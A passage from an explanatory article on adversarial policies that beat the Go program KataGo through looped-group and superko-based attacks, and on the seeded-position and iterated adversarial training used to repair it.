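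A network generalises from one case to another, so it does not need a separate example of each, but Wu thinks it does so unreliably. In his view, some combination of a large enough loop and other unusual features will still make it misjudge the position. Networks seem to need examples across a great many variations of an idea that people often grasp after a few. For example, most of the games in KataGo's week on problem 120 went into a single starting position and its variations, and KataGo still misjudged some of the lines.

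## Programs trained to exploit the looped-group error, and the defences tried

Large loops are so rare that, as far as Wang and colleagues know, no Go player exploited KataGo's misjudgement of them in years of studying with it. They exposed the weakness in 2022 by training a second program purely to beat KataGo. Such a program is called an adversarial policy, or attacker, and its fixed opponent is called the victim.

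The attacker plays Go badly, and most amateurs can beat it. It defeats KataGo only by steering the game towards positions that KataGo misjudges.

### Training against a frozen KataGo

The victim was the strongest KataGo network at the time, frozen so that it could not learn from its losses. The attacker could run any position through the network and read the outputs, but had no access to its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has at least that much access.

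The attacker's network started from random values and trained on games against KataGo. It learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

The attacker also searched differently from a program in self-play, where the search can model the opponent as choosing moves the same way the program does. KataGo chooses moves differently from the attacker, so at each of KataGo's turns, the search drew a move at random according to KataGo's policy. This treats KataGo as a player that never searches. Simulating KataGo's full search would have been more accurate, but would have multiplied the computation by KataGo's number of visits.

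An attacker that starts as a random network loses almost every game to a strong opponent, which gives it little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against an early version of KataGo playing without search, and moved to a stronger version whenever the attacker's win rate passed a threshold. After reaching the final network, they raised its visits in stages to 131,072 per move.

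The first attacker beat a version of KataGo that played without search by getting it to pass too early. A hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass stopped that attack completely. The researchers then trained a new attacker against KataGo with the rule in place, and it learned to capture looped groups. Its training used as much computation as a single V100, a data-centre graphics processor, does in about 2,223 days, or 14% of the computation used to train the KataGo network it attacked.

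### How the cyclic attack unfolds

The attacker first forms a group. KataGo surrounds it, joining its own stones into a loop. The attacker then surrounds the loop from outside. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many chances to save the loop but keeps predicting that it will win, even many moves after the game is lost.

This invented position shows the last stage. A marks the attacker's stones and V the victim's.

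```
A A A A A A A A A
A V V V V V V V A
A V * A A A A V A
A V A . A . A V A
A V A A A A A V A
A V V V V V V V A
A A A A A A A A A
```

The victim's 20 stones have one liberty left, marked with an asterisk. The attacker's inner group has two eyes, so the victim cannot capture it, and the attacker's next move captures the whole loop. The victim loses 20 points and the attacker gains 20, a swing of 40. In a real game the loop is less regular, and the inner group may lack two eyes but have enough liberties to win the race.

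KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game. In one randomly selected game, its estimate swung wildly for about 25 moves during a ko fight, while the attacker's estimate changed much more slowly.

### How often it worked

The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits a move, a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate makes KataGo much stronger than any human. It won 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the true rate at ten million visits could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Even so, search was not a practical defence, because ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

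The attacker used 600 visits a move and gained nothing from using more, so it was not winning by reading more deeply than KataGo. Its search modelled KataGo as playing without any search, and this crude model was enough to beat a KataGo that searched millions of positions. Both results are to be expected if KataGo misvalues the position.

Without retraining, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low but remarkable for a program that loses to amateurs. The attacker's search still predicted KataGo's moves, so the other programs kept departing from the predicted sequence.

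Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the method from the attacker's games and could use it without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the online server KGS, and even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a head start with which a human professional would practically never lose. Pelrine could also adjust the method, and beat Leela Zero playing at 100,000 visits a move, so Leela Zero's better record against the original attacker didn't show that it judged loops correctly. Other players later repeated the attack against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and other programs.

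### Seeded positions again

In mid-December 2022, KataGo's developers adopted the remedy Wu had used for the flying dagger, starting 0.08% of the self-play games in KataGo's public training run from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. The first positions were hand-written and modelled on the attacker's games. As online players found other kinds of loop that KataGo misjudged, the developers added those too, and the share of games started this way grew to a few tenths of a percent.

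The 0.08% share was meant to preserve KataGo's strength in normal play, and is far smaller than the 5 to 10% of outside data in the joseki experiments. But if Wu is right that large, unsafe loops occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, even this share would have raised the number of games with such loops by at least four-fifths. Every seeded game also began at the stage where judging the loop mattered.

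The training worked against the original attacker. By May 2023, KataGo's newest 60-block network beat it in 94.1% of 2,000 games without search, according to the site's *Adversarial policies in Go* page on that network. With 32 visits a move, KataGo won all 50 games. Fifty games are too few to rule out a loss rate of a few percent, but the attacker's results had been getting steadily worse from one KataGo network to the next.

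Wang and colleagues then resumed the attacker's training against the repaired networks. After another 1,155 GPU-days, about half as much as the original training, the attacker began winning again. It still captured looped groups, but in a slightly different way. The researchers later repeated the exercise against newer KataGo networks. The table combines the first results with those in *Adversarial policies in Go* for December 2023 and in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* for May 2024.

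| KataGo network | KataGo's visits per move | Wins for the retrained attacker |
|---|---:|---:|
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The December 2023 and May 2024 networks had received more than twice as much training on seeded loops as the May 2023 network. In February 2024, Wu also added positions from the two newest attacks, but the researchers still trained an attacker that won more than half its games. Its loops were larger and more oblong than the original ones.

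Each network faced an attacker trained specifically to beat it, so the rising percentages don't mean that KataGo was getting worse. The seeded positions did make attacks harder. At 65,536 visits, the retrained attackers in the table won at most 56% of their games, while the original attacker had won 72% against an unrepaired KataGo with ten million visits. Wang and colleagues also found that each gain in win rate took the attacker more computation than before, and thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make exploiting KataGo take too much computation to be practical.

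This was a much harder test than the joseki repair faced, because a player who starts the flying dagger does not usually have a program that has spent months searching for a variation KataGo still gets wrong.

### A different hole

One of the new attackers used no loops. The researchers call its method the gift attack, because KataGo gives away two stones for nothing. The attacker beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits, after training with only 6% as much computation as KataGo had used.

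The trick depends on *superko*, a broader version of the ko rule that forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo plays a stone that lets the attacker capture two stones. KataGo then needs to recapture one, but superko forbids this because it would repeat an earlier position. As a result, a dead group of the attacker's comes back to life.

KataGo's network has an input marking moves that superko forbids, and KataGo had trained under the rule. Wu found that the network's raw outputs did not change when the superko rule did. Wu's best guess is that the rule matters so rarely that the network never learned to account for it here, especially since the same shape is harmless when the moves come in a different order.

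Wu describes the error as a blind spot in both the policy and the value, only two or three moves deep. It is therefore easier to correct with more search than an error about a large loop, and the attack became less effective as KataGo's visits increased.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The seeded positions always lagged behind the attackers. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* describes an attempt to automate the whole cycle of attack and repair. The researchers started with the original attacker and the KataGo network it had beaten, and ran nine rounds:

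1. They trained KataGo until its results stopped improving, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself.
2. They then froze KataGo and trained the attacker against it until the attacker won most games or used up its computing budget.

KataGo now played against the attacker from the start of the game, so nobody had to choose the positions. The researchers also accepted a larger loss of ordinary playing strength than KataGo's developers would have.

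With at least 16 visits a move, each new version of KataGo usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones. At 256 visits, its win rate quickly rose above 95% but seldom reached 100%, even though the attacker played terribly overall. The next attacker generally found a way to beat the new version. The ninth and last attacker won 42% of its games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits, after training with about a quarter of the computation that KataGo had used.

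That attacker had trained in all the earlier rounds, which might have given it an advantage, so the researchers trained another one that had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo. It started from an early stage of the original attacker, before that program had learned to exploit loops, and it still learned a cyclic attack. With less than 5% of KataGo's computation, it won 81% of games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and its progress had levelled off.

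By contrast, once the original attacker could beat the unrepaired KataGo at low visits, it soon learned to beat it at high visits too. The nine rounds had therefore made KataGo harder to exploit when it searched a reasonable amount, although the ninth attacker's 42% win rate shows that it could still be exploited.

All nine attackers used looped groups. They differed in the size and position of the loop and especially in the shape of the group inside it. The ninth tended to use a very small inner group. A person would see these as minor variations, none much harder to defend against than the others, but what KataGo learned from one attacker did not reliably carry over to the next.

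Nine attacks may have been too few. Training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defences, so the researchers suggest looking for ways to generate attacks with less computation, so that a program could train against many more of them.

### Why each repair leaves other loops

Wu, who commented on an early draft of the paper, thinks people shouldn't conclude much from the particular loop an attacker uses. Little pushes an attacker to keep exploring once it has found an error it can exploit to win, so which error it finds is partly chance.

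There are many kinds of looped-group position. The loop may have a large eye, a small one or none, and its stones may be solidly or loosely connected. The group inside may be alive, dead or unsettled, and there may be another loop within the first. Each of these differences can change who wins, as can everything that complicates an ordinary capturing race. Wu thinks programs misjudge loops because too little of what the network learns from ordinary races, which self-play covers reasonably well, carries over to them.

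This also helps reconcile the attackers' success with Wu's remark to Go Magic that KataGo now gets most of the known cases right. Suppose KataGo judged 99 out of 100 kinds of loop correctly. An ordinary opponent would hardly ever reach the remaining one, and a player using KataGo for analysis might never notice it, but an attacker that can reliably steer the game there could win nearly every time.

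### Changing the network

FAR.AI's vision transformer also lost to looped-group attacks, despite its different design. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of its games to the original attacker, which had never trained against it. After retraining, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

The vision transformer misjudged loops even on an 11 by 11 board, so the long distances on a full-sized board cannot fully explain its errors. The researchers do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

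*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025) reports more encouraging results from ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional blocks, which process nearby points, with transformer blocks, which relate points across the whole board. Compared with a purely convolutional network, ResTNet cut the mean squared error in recognising circular patterns from 2.58 to 1.07, and the success rate of an adversarial program's attacks from 70.44% to 23.91%. It also read ladders more accurately and won more games against a set of ordinary KataGo networks.

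However, the attack still succeeds nearly a quarter of the time, so the weakness remains. The figure would also be more reassuring if the attacker had been retrained specifically against ResTNet. KataGo's seeded training had reduced a fixed attacker to no wins in 50 games, but retraining the attacker undid much of that improvement.

On 29 July 2026, KataGo's developers released version 1.17.0, the first official version to support transformer networks. They describe these networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. The first transformers joined the public training run on 25 August, and the developers prepared to switch self-play to them. By mid-September they suspected that training problems were keeping the new networks from reaching full strength.

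No one appears to have published a test of the new networks on looped groups or the flying dagger, and the developers' announcements contain no results on either. The online game-review service AI Sensei moved its servers to the strongest transformer within about a week of its release. In *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, AI Sensei promises "fewer misreads in complicated fights", but gives no test results. The new networks' higher ratings don't show whether the blind spots remain, since those ratings come from games among KataGo networks. Wu's assessment does not cover the new networks, because Go Magic published the interview four months before their release.

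Wang and colleagues published their code, so anyone with enough hardware could run the test on looped groups. It would take a lot of computing if the new networks hold up as well as the May 2023 one, which took 1,155 GPU-days of retraining to beat.
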